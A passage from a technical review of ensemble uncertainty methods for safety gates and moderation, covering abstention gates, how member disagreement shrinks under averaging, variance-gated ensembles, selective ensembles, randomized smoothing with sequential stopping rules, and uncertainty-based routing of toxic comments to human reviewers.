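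The image results were weaker. On the celebrity photographs, the gate and interval width performed almost equally for prediction error, at 0.006 on the scale above. Abstaining on about 30% of the photographs left an average error of 7.80 years, slightly more than the 7.68 years of a plain interval network that never abstained. SelectiveNet, an earlier network with a gate but no intervals, reached 6.29 years at a similar acceptance rate. On the X-rays, thresholds chosen on validation data worked poorly on the 200 test images. A threshold meant to accept 90% of images accepted 68%, and one meant to accept 30% accepted none.

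### Inputs unlike the training data

None of these tests introduced a real distribution shift. Rubi and Katz imitated one on the tabular datasets by finding the input variable that best tracked the errors and treating the top fifth of its values as unfamiliar. With thresholds set to accept 70% of all inputs, they measured how much more often each signal led to abstention in that group. The median rise was 5 percentage points for width, 13 and 17 for the two kinds of disagreement, and 19 for the trained gate. They concede that this is weak evidence, because they used the errors to choose the group. Still, abstention rose more with disagreement than with width, which reverses the order of the two signals in the other tests.

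A toy network from Pearce and colleagues shows why interval width might fail for inputs unlike the training data. The network has a single adjustable weight, and all its training data lie at an input of 1.0, where it learns an upper bound of 0.9. At an input of 2.0 it gives an upper bound of 1.8, because it multiplies the input by the weight. Nothing in the data supports that number, and a single network's output doesn't show this, but several networks can disagree about such inputs. In a small experiment with 30 resampled networks, Paass found that the middle half of their outputs spanned 0.13 on average for inputs in the training data and 0.29 for other inputs.

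Heskes suggested that a wide prediction interval shows that an input lies where training data are scarce. But the interval can be just as wide because the target is noisy there, and its width alone does not show which is the cause. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using even confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence intervals also widen for other reasons, and their assumptions fail exactly where data are scarce.

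### What carries over to yes-or-no labels

Paass's experiment is close to classification because its target takes only two values, 0.1 and 0.9. A noisy rule on eight yes-or-no inputs makes one value nine times as likely as the other, so the expected value is always 0.82 or 0.18. The central 80% of the networks' outputs contained the expected value for 77% of the 256 possible inputs with the smallest network, and for 70% with the larger ones. A confidence interval for a label's probability therefore makes sense, and the warning about √M applies to classifiers too. If the members of a classifier are trained on resampled data, their spread estimates the sampling error of one model's score, and dividing it by √M understates that error.

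The prediction interval does not carry over to classification, since a label can only be 0 or 1, and the separate noise estimate doesn't either. For numerical targets, two inputs can have the same predicted mean but very different noise, so interval width adds information to the point estimate. For a label, the probability determines the noise, so the closest counterpart of interval width is how near the averaged score is to 0.5. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore consider intervals less relevant to classification, where the main task is to calibrate the scores.

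By analogy, disagreement might also be a worse reason than the averaged score to send a case to review, but these experiments cannot settle that, and Rubi and Katz leave classification to future work. The trained gate is easier to transfer to classification because SelectiveNet's method for training one works with any loss, including classification losses. However, the gate has to be trained together with the predictor. When Rubi and Katz instead added a gate to an already trained interval network, the error on accepted inputs was higher on 15 of the 18 tabular datasets, with a median increase of 5.6% across all 18.

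## Image classifiers averaged in groups: a signal that fades as members are added

Rubi and Katz used five members in every ensemble, so their results cannot separate the standard error from the member spread. Kirsch varied the number of image classifiers averaged together and observed how their disagreement changed.

### Seven ways to group 24 networks

Kirsch used 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck. The test was to recognise images from outside CIFAR-10, in this case house numbers from the SVHN collection. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has to assign even a house number to one of its ten classes, so any sign that the image doesn't belong must come from the probabilities it gives those classes.

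1. Divide the 24 networks into groups of equal size. Kirsch used groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12.
2. Average the probabilities within each group.
3. Compute the mutual information between label and group, treating each group's average as if it came from a single member.
4. Rank the images by this value. The higher it is, the more likely the image is to be foreign.

On the house numbers, mutual information collapsed towards zero as the groups grew, but detection worsened only slowly. Kirsch measured detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random house number ranks above a random CIFAR-10 image. The AUROC axis in Kirsch's plot runs from 0.970 to 0.985, so the loss was at most about two percentage points.

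The experiment in effect tests the standard error. If single networks vary with standard deviation s, averages of M networks vary with standard deviation s/√M. A gate that compares group averages therefore measures the standard error, even if its designer believes it measures disagreement between models. This can happen when a gate combines several outside services and each service averages its own models before returning a score.

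The table shows how random grouping should affect the disagreement on one input. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured by Kirsch. On average over all possible groupings into S groups, (S − 1)/23 of the variance lies between the groups.

| Groups | Networks per group, M | Standard deviation of the averages | Variance between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
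| 24 | 1 | 1.00 s | 100% | 0% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.71 s | 48% | 52% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.58 s | 30% | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 s | 22% | 78% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.41 s | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.35 s | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.29 s | 4% | 96% |

For input A, single models have a spread of about 0.30, and averages of twelve such models have a spread of about 0.09. An alarm set at 0.10 would normally sound for the single models but not for the averages.

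The experiment had only 24 networks, so larger groups also meant fewer groups and a noisier estimate of spread. For roughly normal scores, the typical error of the estimated variance is about 30% of its true value with 24 averages and about 140% with two. This noise probably explains much of the fall in AUROC, since shrinking every image's signal by the same factor would have left the ranking unchanged. But having fewer groups can't explain why the signal itself collapsed. In a toy regression problem, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten while increasing their size from 1 to 64 networks, and the disagreement between the groups still vanished.

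### The lost disagreement is inside the groups

Regrouping doesn't change the 24 networks or their scores, so their total disagreement must stay the same. Kirsch uses the chain rule for mutual information to show where it goes:

I(label; network) = I(label; group) + I(label; network, given the group).

The first term on the right is disagreement between the group averages. The second is the average disagreement among the networks inside a group. To derive the rule, start from the earlier definition of mutual information, H(p̄) − mean of H(p_m), then subtract and add the mean entropy of the group averages:

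H(p̄) − mean of H(p_m) = [H(p̄) − mean of H(group averages)] + [mean of H(group averages) − mean of H(p_m)].

As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average of infinitely many networks. The first bracketed term therefore goes to zero, and the second makes up the whole total.

Suppose four networks give an input the scores 0.05, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.85. Their total mutual information is 0.413 bits. If the first two form one group and the last two another, the group averages are 0.40 and 0.50, and only 0.007 bits of the total are between the groups, while 0.406 are within them. A gate that receives 0.40 and 0.50 will treat its two sources as roughly in agreement, although the individual networks disagree.

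If the two low scores instead formed one group and the two high scores the other, the averages would be 0.10 and 0.80, with 0.397 bits of disagreement between the groups and 0.016 within them. Random grouping rarely separates the scores of a large ensemble this cleanly, but groups in practice may not be random. If each group has its own training data, the group averages settle at different values as members are added, so some disagreement between groups remains. Kirsch's argument does not cover this case because it assumes that all the networks come from one distribution.

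When groups are explicit, a simple fix is for each group to return its internal spread along with its average, because the gate cannot recover that spread from the averages alone. The gate can then add the spread within groups to the spread between their averages.

### A weaker signal that still ranks well

AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so halving every value leaves it unchanged, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would then sound less often. Kirsch's second set of experiments, which enlarged the networks themselves, shows how far ranking and signal strength can diverge. He trained simple networks on handwritten digits, varying their width (the number of units in a layer) from 1 to 128 times a base size, and used pictures of clothing as the foreign images.

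| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mean mutual information, digits | Mean mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement on the clothing images fell by half from the narrowest networks to the widest, yet the AUROC rose slightly. Disagreement on the digit images fell by a factor of four, so the ratio of clothing disagreement to digit disagreement doubled.

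Suppose an engineer had set an alarm for the narrowest networks at 0.134, halfway between the two means. With the widest networks, the mean for clothing is 0.110, below the threshold. The alarm would miss many foreign images that it used to catch, even though the AUROC had risen. The engineer could avoid this by resetting the threshold after every change of model, for instance to the level that 5% of familiar inputs exceed. This requires no foreign examples and keeps the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs steady, so a better ranking can lead to better detection.

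The entropy of the averaged prediction had a higher AUROC than mutual information at every width, but by less than one percentage point. In the informal note that preceded the paper, signed Andreas (2021), Kirsch had already questioned whether disagreement is a good detector of foreign inputs in general. Suppose every network learned to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it was given a foreign image. Each network would be as uncertain as possible, but their predictions would be identical, so the mutual information would be zero, as it is for input B.

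### Whether a wide network is an ensemble already

Wider networks disagree less, which is surprising because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, and that ought to leave more room for disagreement. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), by Fellaji and Pennerath, reports a similar loss of disagreement in experiments that include ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch notes that the paper doesn't explain this loss.

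His own suggestion is implicit ensembling. Each layer of a network adds up the outputs of many units, and some image networks also average over different parts of the picture, so a wide network might behave like an average of many smaller networks inside it. Several wide networks would then form an ensemble of ensembles, and the spread between them would be something like a standard error. If this were right, averaging inside each network would already have reduced the spread, even if the designer didn't divide it by √M.

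Kirsch became more cautious about this idea between versions. The September 2024 version proposes that implicit ensembling causes the loss of disagreement, while the version published in 2025 calls this a hypothesis. The later version also discusses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks of infinite width. In Kirsch's account, such networks all reach the same function under suitable training conditions, whatever their random starting values, so their disagreement vanishes. This could explain the trend without implicit ensembling. Kirsch thinks the two explanations may be connected but calls the connection speculative.

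His main evidence for hidden ensembles comes from splitting larger networks, including modern image networks, into sub-models. The sub-models disagreed where the complete networks had not. This finding makes the hypothesis more plausible and might be useful in practice, but parts of a network can disagree even if the network is not an average of them.

The digit results are also evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the number of independent sub-models grows in proportion to the network's width. Making a network 128 times as wide should then have reduced disagreement by a factor of roughly 128, but it fell only by a factor of two on clothing and four on digits, and hardly changed beyond a width of 32. If the sub-models exist, they must either share much of their error or grow in number far more slowly than the width. Kirsch raises the possibility that large general-purpose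 models, which would include language models, lose disagreement in the same way.

### Variance-gated ensembles

A different line of work builds the undivided spread into the prediction itself. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, proposed to multiply each class probability by a weight,

1 − exp(−p̄/(k·s)),

where p̄ and s are the average and the spread of the members' probabilities for that class, and k is a positive number that the user chooses. Despite its name, this variance gate doesn't allow or block anything. The weight is close to 1 when the average is large compared with the spread, and close to 0 when the spread dominates. After the multiplication, each member's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026), the weighting also became a layer of the network, which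 learns a separate k for each class during training.

For input A, with five members and k = 1, the class "unsafe" has an average of 0.20 and a spread of 0.34, so its weight is 1 − exp(−0.59), or 0.45. With a hundred members in the same proportions, the spread is 0.30 and the weight is similar, at 0.48. If the formula had used s/√M instead, the weight would have been 0.73 with five members and 0.999 with a hundred. The correction would have almost disappeared in the larger ensemble, even though one member in five still disagreed.

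For a safety classifier, however, the weighted probabilities move in the wrong direction. With a yes-or-no label, both classes have the same spread, because each member's probability of "safe" is 1 minus its probability of "unsafe". The class with the higher average therefore always gets the larger weight. For A, "safe" gets a weight of 0.91 and "unsafe" gets 0.45. After rescaling, the averaged unsafe score drops from 0.20 to 0.15, so one member's disagreement makes the input look safer.

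A larger k suppresses the minority view more strongly, although Gillis and colleagues interpret a high k as tolerance for disagreement. They found that ensembles of independently trained networks learned values of about 4 on CIFAR-10. At k = 4, the same five scores give a weighted average of 0.12.

Gillis and colleagues' other proposal is more suitable as an alarm. It compares the two most probable classes and abstains unless the gap between their averages exceeds k times the sum of their spreads. For a yes-or-no label, the rule abstains whenever p̄ lies within k spreads of 0.5. At k = 1, it abstains on A with five members and, narrowly, with a hundred. If it used the standard error instead of the spread, it would accept A in both cases.

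This rule has a gap of its own, which the researchers point out. If all members give 0.45, the spread is zero and the rule accepts the prediction, however ambiguous it is. They therefore turn the ratio R, the gap divided by the summed spreads, into a score:

margin score = 1 − (1 − exp(−R)) × (average of the top class).

High values mean the prediction is untrustworthy. The table compares input A with input B, which every member scores 0.20, and input C, which every member scores 0.45. The s/√M columns show a variant that Gillis and colleagues do not use.

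| Input | Using s, 5 members | Using s, 100 members | Using s/√M, 5 members | Using s/√M, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When the score uses the undivided spread, A ranks as the least trustworthy of the three at either ensemble size. When it uses the standard error, A ranks as more trustworthy than C, and with a hundred members it is indistinguishable from B. The order changes even at a fixed ensemble size because the score combines the spread with the average, and no single threshold can undo the effect.

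### How the margin score compares with entropy

Gillis and colleagues compared the margin score with mutual information and with measures that compare members in pairs. On CIFAR-10, the margin score ranked the images almost the same way as mutual information, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. They attribute the difference to disagreement about improbable classes, which the margin score leaves out by design. A yes-or-no classifier has no other classes to leave out, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably the better guide to how the score would behave there.

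Agreement with mutual information doesn't show that either score detects mistakes. Another test measures how much of each score's total comes from a few images, but not whether those images were misclassified.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained on house numbers and treated CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign, the reverse of Kirsch's arrangement. They used a kind of ensemble that needs less computation because its members are separate output layers on one shared network. With five output layers, the margin score reached an AUROC of 0.941, which differed from that of mutual information by no more than the variation between training runs. At a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images, the margin score wrongly flagged 17% of the familiar ones.

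With ten output layers the false-alarm rate rose to 24%, and with a hundred the AUROC fell to about 0.92. The score uses the spread without dividing it by √M, so that division cannot be the cause, and leaving it out does not guarantee that a larger ensemble detects foreign inputs as well as a small one. The output layers train together on one network, so the version with a hundred is a newly trained model rather than the old one with 95 members added, and its spread may behave differently. For a hybrid that also switches off random units at each run, the margin score stayed at 0.934 regardless of the number of output layers and runs, about two percentage points above the other measures.

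Gillis and colleagues describe their score as a complement to the entropy-based measures that gives similar results with less computation. It saves the most computation relative to the pairwise measures when there are many members and classes. With a thousand classes and a hundred members, the margin score was about 320 times as fast as one pairwise measure but only five times as fast as mutual information. With two classes, both would take almost no computation compared with running the networks. None of the experiments replaced s with s/√M, so the argument for the undivided spread rests on the formula, not on these results.

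They also don't settle what happens under two conditions that are common in safety work. If one class is very rare, as unsafe inputs usually are, the margin may be poorly defined and the spread may partly reflect that rarity. If one kind of error is more harmful than the other, a single margin may discard information the decision needs. The score treats an average of 0.5 as the point of greatest doubt, but a gate that blocks at 0.2 needs a measure of doubt near 0.2.

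The 2025 experiments also showed that long training can remove the signal, independently of averaging. Some ensembles with a hundred output layers gave different predictions across layers early in training, but nearly the same predictions after long training. The spread s was then close to zero, so p̄/(k·s) was enormous for any reasonable k, and changing k had no effect. Gillis and colleagues suggest using this insensitivity to k to detect lost diversity, which may need a change in how the ensemble is trained.

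## Selective ensembles and randomized smoothing: where the standard error is the right test

In the cases so far, dividing the spread by √M caused trouble because the decision depended on a single outcome or on the disagreement itself. Other decisions depend on the average. A bank may want to know what its training procedure usually predicts for an applicant across random seeds. The designer of an image classifier may want the label that a network gives to most noisy copies of a picture. More networks or more copies make the answers to these questions more reliable, so the right measure of uncertainty should shrink as their number grows.

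### Would another training run give the same answer?

Two networks trained the same way can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual cases. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, varying only the random seed that sets a network's starting values. In a random sample of these networks, at least two disagreed on 57% of the test cases from a set of German credit records, and on between 4% and 10% of those from each of the other six datasets.

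Their remedy is the selective ensemble, which abstains when the vote is too close:

1. Train n networks with the same procedure, drawing the random choices afresh for each.
2. Run all n on the input and count the votes for the two most popular labels.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split that many votes at least as unevenly, in either direction.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the most popular label. Otherwise abstain.

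With probability at least 1 − α, the ensemble either abstains or returns the label that the training procedure produces most often for the input. The guarantee needs no assumption about the data or the type of model, but each network must be an independent draw from the training procedure.

The table shows the test at α = 0.05. If the networks were evenly split in the long run, the standard error of the majority's share would be 0.5/√n. The third column compares the observed share with this standard error.

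| Votes | Majority share | Standard errors above one half | Probability under a fair coin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 2.5 | 0.021 | answers |
| 6 to 4 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.75 | abstains |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 2.0 | 0.057 | abstains |
| 120 to 80 | 60% | 2.8 | 0.006 | answers |

The exact calculation is slightly stricter than the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors, so 60 to 40 narrowly fails. The last three rows have the same majority share, and only the number of networks changes the result. An ensemble of ten gives an answer if at most one network disagrees with the majority, an ensemble of a hundred if at most 39 disagree, and an ensemble of 10,000 even if 49% disagree. Five networks can never pass, because a fair coin gives five identical results in a row 6.25% of the time.

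### Consistent answers and correct ones

Black and colleagues tested ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks at α = 0.05. The last column below follows from their published averages.

| Dataset | Single networks disagree | Ten networks abstain | Twenty networks abstain | Wrong answers among those given, twenty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57% | 29% | 17% | 20% |
| Income | 9% | 4% | 2% | 15% |
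| Seizures | 6% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Warfarin dose | 10% | 5% | 3% | 31% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8% | 4% | 2% | 17% |
| Clothing images | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Colon tissue images | 4% | 3% | 2% | 6% |

No two selective ensembles returned different labels for any test case, in up to 276 comparisons per case. The ensembles of five could not disagree because they always abstained. For ensembles of ten with two labels, the result is not very surprising either. Even on an input that splits the networks exactly in half, two such ensembles would return opposite labels only about once in 4,300 pairs, because each would have to reach a lopsided vote by chance.

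The warfarin data show that ensembles can be this consistent and still often be wrong. The task is to predict whether a patient needs a low, medium or high dose of the blood thinner. Ensembles of twenty models answered for 97% of patients and never contradicted one another, yet about 31% of their answers were wrong. Black and colleagues distinguish consistency from accuracy, and point out that a training procedure may reliably produce the wrong label.

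Abstention catches some mistakes, since close votes tend to occur on hard cases, but it catches fewer as the ensemble grows. On the German credit data, the averages imply that ensembles of ten abstained on about half of the cases that an ordinary majority vote would have got wrong, while ensembles of twenty abstained on only about a third. The larger ensemble is better for someone who wants to know the procedure's usual answer, because it resolves more of the close votes, but worse for someone using abstention as an alarm for mistakes.

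Input A from the first section has the same problem. Suppose each member votes "unsafe" when its score is above 0.5, so that one in five votes "unsafe" and the rest vote "safe". With ten members the vote is 8 to 2 and the ensemble abstains, but with fifteen it is 12 to 3 and the ensemble returns "safe". Adding members makes it clearer how most models from this procedure would label A, but not whether the fifth that vote "unsafe" are wrong.

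### A classifier defined as a majority vote

Black and colleagues took their test from work on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's label. Randomized smoothing defends against this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and taking a majority vote over their labels. The votes all come from the same network, not from separately trained models.

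*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines the smoothed classifier's output as the label the network is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Because this label is itself the target, the only uncertainty about it comes from sampling a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and sampling more copies reduces that uncertainty.

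Cohen and colleagues make a prediction by classifying n noisy copies of the input and applying the same two-sided vote test as above. On ImageNet photographs, with α = 0.001, the classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Abstention should become rarer here as votes accumulate, because each abstention meant only that there were too few votes to identify the majority.

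A second procedure certifies how large a change to the image the output can withstand:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true share, with an error rate α of 0.001. If p is not above one half, abstain.
4. Otherwise return the label with the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

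With probability at least 99.9%, either the procedure abstains or no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed output. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with the full range of brightness set to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower bound is 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, and R is 0.63. This radius covers changes such as 5 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. With only 1,000 copies and the same 90% share, the bound drops to 0.867 and R to 0.56. With infinitely many copies at that share, R would be 0.64, so the radius approaches a limit set by the network and the noise.

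The certificate can also apply to a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. They warn that an attacker can make the classifier abstain by crafting inputs on which the vote is nearly even. If a gate sent every abstention to a person, such an attacker could overload the reviewers.

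### Stopping before the last member

The same reasoning can save computation in a safety gate. If the gate only checks whether the averaged score is above a threshold, it can run the ensemble members one at a time and stop once it is clear which side of the threshold the average falls on.

One version of this has no statistical risk. If an ensemble has a hundred members and the gate blocks an input when the averaged score is at least 0.30, the remaining members can add anything from 0 to 100 − m to S, the sum of the first m scores. The gate can therefore block as soon as S reaches 30 and allow as soon as S + 100 − m falls below 30. If every member gives an input 0.90, the gate blocks it after 34 members. If every member gives 0.02, the gate needs 72 members to allow it. Because most traffic is harmless, the exact rule saves little computation on most inputs.

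Larger savings require the gate to stop when the answer is very probable but not yet certain. A 5% test has a 5% error rate only if the gate runs it once. The error rate is higher if the gate computes the standard error after each member and stops when the average is about two standard errors from the threshold. Even when the long-run average lies exactly on the threshold, the running average fluctuates, and each further test is another chance for it to be that far away. For roughly normal averages, two evenly spaced tests give a false result about 8% of the time, ten about 19% and fifty about 32%. With no limit on the number of members, a false result is eventually certain.

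Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes the first test as using up the whole allowed error rate α, leaving none for a second. He gives two ways to spread α over repeated tests. The simpler is to test only after 1, 2, 4, 8, … votes, with error rates α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, so that their sum never exceeds α however long the process runs.

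The other method uses an imaginary betting game to test whether the votes are evenly split in the long run. A bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each vote at even odds, guided by the earlier votes. If the split is even, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the stake after every vote and stop when it reaches 20, for α = 0.05.

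With Voráček's betting rule, six unanimous votes bring the stake only to 14, but seven bring it to about 27, which is enough to stop. The fixed test needs six unanimous votes, so being able to stop at any time requires only one extra vote on easy inputs. It requires many more when the vote is close. At 120 to 80, which the fixed test passes comfortably, the stake is only about 3 and the gate has to continue collecting votes.

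On CIFAR-10 images, Voráček measured how many noisy copies each method needed to decide whether it could certify a given radius. At a radius of 0.5, the betting method needed 531 on average and the doubling schedule 635. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues (2022), which splits the budget evenly over four fixed sample sizes, needed 1,976. The standard procedure always uses 100,000. These methods count votes, but *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a similar technique to averages of bounded scores, which is closer to the case of a gate that uses an averaged score.

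### When the ensemble has a fixed size

Randomized smoothing can draw unlimited noisy copies of an input, but a deployed ensemble has a fixed number of members, M. The average of m members estimates the average of all M with standard error s√(1/m − 1/M), which is zero once every member has run. Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, use this finite size to work out when a majority vote can stop early. They run the members in random order, calculate the probability of every possible sequence of vote counts, and find the stopping rule that runs the fewest members for a given rate of disagreement with the full vote. Because the calculation covers whole sequences, it already accounts for checking the vote repeatedly.

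They tested the rules on random forests, each an ensemble of 101 decision trees. The rule in the table adapts to the typical votes in a held-out sample and may disagree with the full forest on 0.1% of inputs on average.

| Task | Trees run, on average | Error of the full forest | Error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 13% | 4.05% | 4.07% |
| Diabetes | 17% | 14.17% | 14.16% |
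| Skin colour | 1% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Winner of a computer game | 71% | 42.43% | 42.43% |

The rule skips more trees when the trees agree more. In the computer game the votes are often close, so the rule runs most of the forest. On the skin task it usually stops after a single tree. Disagreement stays within the promised 0.1%, but the error rate triples because it was so low to begin with, which is a danger for safety classifiers.

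An average rate also doesn't show which inputs the disagreements fall on. If one input in a thousand is unsafe, a gate could disagree with the full ensemble on every unsafe input and still meet a limit of 0.1%. Kalman and Moscovich also provide rules that keep the disagreement rate below the limit for every possible split of the full vote. These rules seem better for a gate, and even the most cautious of them often cut computation by 70% to 90% at the same limit. But the method applies to majority votes, so a gate that averages scores or uses a threshold other than one half would need an adapted version.

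Any such rule predicts only what the full ensemble would decide. Kalman and Moscovich note that this is further from the true label than even the vote of infinitely many models, since it ignores the randomness in both the building of this particular ensemble and its training data.

### Other recent stopping rules

Some recent stopping rules rely on signals that are less reliable than they look. *SQUAD* (2026) combines networks that can each return an answer at several intermediate stages. At each stage, the rule takes the networks that voted for the winning label and uses the standard error to compute a 95% lower bound on their average confidence. It stops if the bound is high enough. For input A with five members, the four that favour "safe" have an average confidence of 0.95 and a lower bound of about 0.91. The calculation leaves out the fifth member's score of 0.80 for "unsafe". Because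 the rule uses the same 95% level at every stage, the error rate for the whole sequence can also exceed 5%.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) uses the change in the ensemble's prediction after the latest model joins as one criterion for stopping. That change shrinks automatically as the ensemble grows, because a new member moves the average by its distance from the old average divided by the new number of members. For example, a hundredth member that scores 0.80 moves an average of 0.20 by only 0.006. A small change is good evidence that the average has settled, but it gives almost no information about whether the members agree.

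Other work concerns how many models to put in the ensemble. *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2026) tests whether the members' average performance has improved on a baseline. This test again concerns an average, and an ensemble's log-likelihood is never worse than its members' average. *Screen Before You Add* (2026) reduces the work of deciding whether a resource-intensive model should join. Its safe version rejects a candidate only when even the most favourable remaining predictions would not make it useful enough, much like the exact stopping rule above. A faster version predicts the missing outputs and sometimes rejects a useful model, and the paper leaves the correction for repeated checks to future work.

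Early stopping conflicts with an alarm on member spread. In the hundred-member version of input A, twenty members dissent, but the first seven include none of them about 20% of the time. A gate that stopped after seven unanimous votes would then predict the majority correctly but record a spread close to zero. To have a 95% chance of including at least one dissenter, the gate must run at least thirteen members, even if the majority is clear sooner.

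## Toxic comments: which ones a human should review

A human reviewer can find a comment's true label but takes far longer than an ensemble. Websites that moderate comments usually receive more than their moderators can read, so a classifier decides most cases alone and passes a limited share to a person. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two rules for choosing that share.

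### Most uncertain first or most toxic first

The researchers trained their classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested them on two sets. The first contains other comments from the same source, about 9.6% of them toxic. The second contains about a million comments from some 50 English-language news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. The second set simulates deployment because its topics and years differ from those of the training data.

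Every classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to label text. One was a deep ensemble of ten such networks. The simulation had four steps:

1. Give every comment a score p̄, the probability that it is toxic. For an ensemble, this is the averaged score.
2. Rank the comments. The toxic-first rule ranks them by p̄ and the uncertain-first rule by p̄(1 − p̄).
3. Send the top share α of the ranking to a moderator, who always gives the right label.
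4. Let the classifier label the rest as toxic if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5.

The quantity p̄(1 − p̄) is the outcome variance from the first section. Neither rule uses member spread or the standard error, so the study doesn't test either measure. The two rules differ only in how they treat scores above 0.5. A comment with a score of 0.97 is near the front of the toxic-first queue but has low priority under the uncertain-first rule.

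Kivlichan and her or his co-authors' basic measure is review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have labelled wrongly. It determines the accuracy of classifier and moderator together:

collaborative accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency.

For example, suppose the classifier is right 92% of the time and moderators review 10% of comments. If the classifier would have mislabeled 30% of those, correcting them raises the combined accuracy to 95%. The researchers preferred a collaborative AUROC, which is the AUROC after moderators have corrected the reviewed comments.

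### Which rule won at which review share

The uncertain-first rule had higher collaborative AUROC than the toxic-first rule on both test sets at every review share from 0.1% to 20%. On Wikipedia, the choice of rule also mattered more than any change of classifier. The uncertain-first rule had higher collaborative accuracy on Wikipedia at small review shares, but the toxic-first rule had higher accuracy above about 10%. On the news comments, with standard training, the best toxic-first system overtook the best uncertain-first system in accuracy at about 5%.

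The 10% figure is approximate. For Wikipedia, the paper's captions place the switch at 2%, 10% or 15%, depending on the measure. For a single classifier, all three measures depend on how many errors the moderators catch, so the switch should come at the same percentage for each. The captions sometimes compare the best of several classifiers, which may explain part of the difference.

The best rule differs between AUROC and accuracy, probably because the two metrics weigh errors differently. Wikipedia has about nine non-toxic comments for every toxic one, and the news sites have about 39. On Wikipedia, a toxic comment at the bottom of the ranking therefore lowers AUROC about nine times as much as a non-toxic comment at the top, while accuracy counts each as one error. The uncertain-first rule doesn't use early reviews on the highest scores, so it reaches further down the ranking and can find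 more of the toxic comments that the classifier missed.

If the scores had been calibrated, the toxic-first rule could not have achieved higher accuracy than the uncertain-first rule. The classifier would mislabel a comment with probability p̄ when the score is below 0.5 and 1 − p̄ when it is above. This probability is highest near 0.5, where the uncertain-first rule starts. Higher accuracy under the toxic-first rule therefore suggests that confident "toxic" labels were wrong more often than their scores implied. Kivlichan and colleagues similarly attribute the toxic-first rule's advantage to the classifiers' high rate of false positives. When they trained with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight, the toxic-first rule no longer had higher review efficiency on either test set.

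Averaging ten networks raised AUROC very little, from 0.973 to 0.974 on Wikipedia and from 0.780 to 0.785 on the news comments. Although the ensemble's AUROC was lower on the news comments, its accuracy was higher, at 96% compared with 92% on Wikipedia, but only because toxic comments are rarer there. Labelling every news comment harmless would have been right about 97.5% of the time.

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, later tested the uncertain-first rule on 40,000 Wikipedia comments, film reviews and newsgroup posts. They ranked cases by least confidence because it performed more consistently than the other measures they tested, including mutual information. For two labels, this gives the same order as ranking by p̄(1 − p̄). Sending the least confident cases to a simulated moderator raised the F1 score, a measure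 of classification accuracy, by 5.1% to 11.2%.

They stop reviewing where the gain over a random choice of cases is largest. At that point, the next case in the queue is about as likely to be misclassified as an average case. For their best classifiers on the Wikipedia comments, that likelihood is about 6%. Whether this is a sensible place to stop depends on how much harm the remaining errors do, which is not part of the rule.

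### Costs determine what to review

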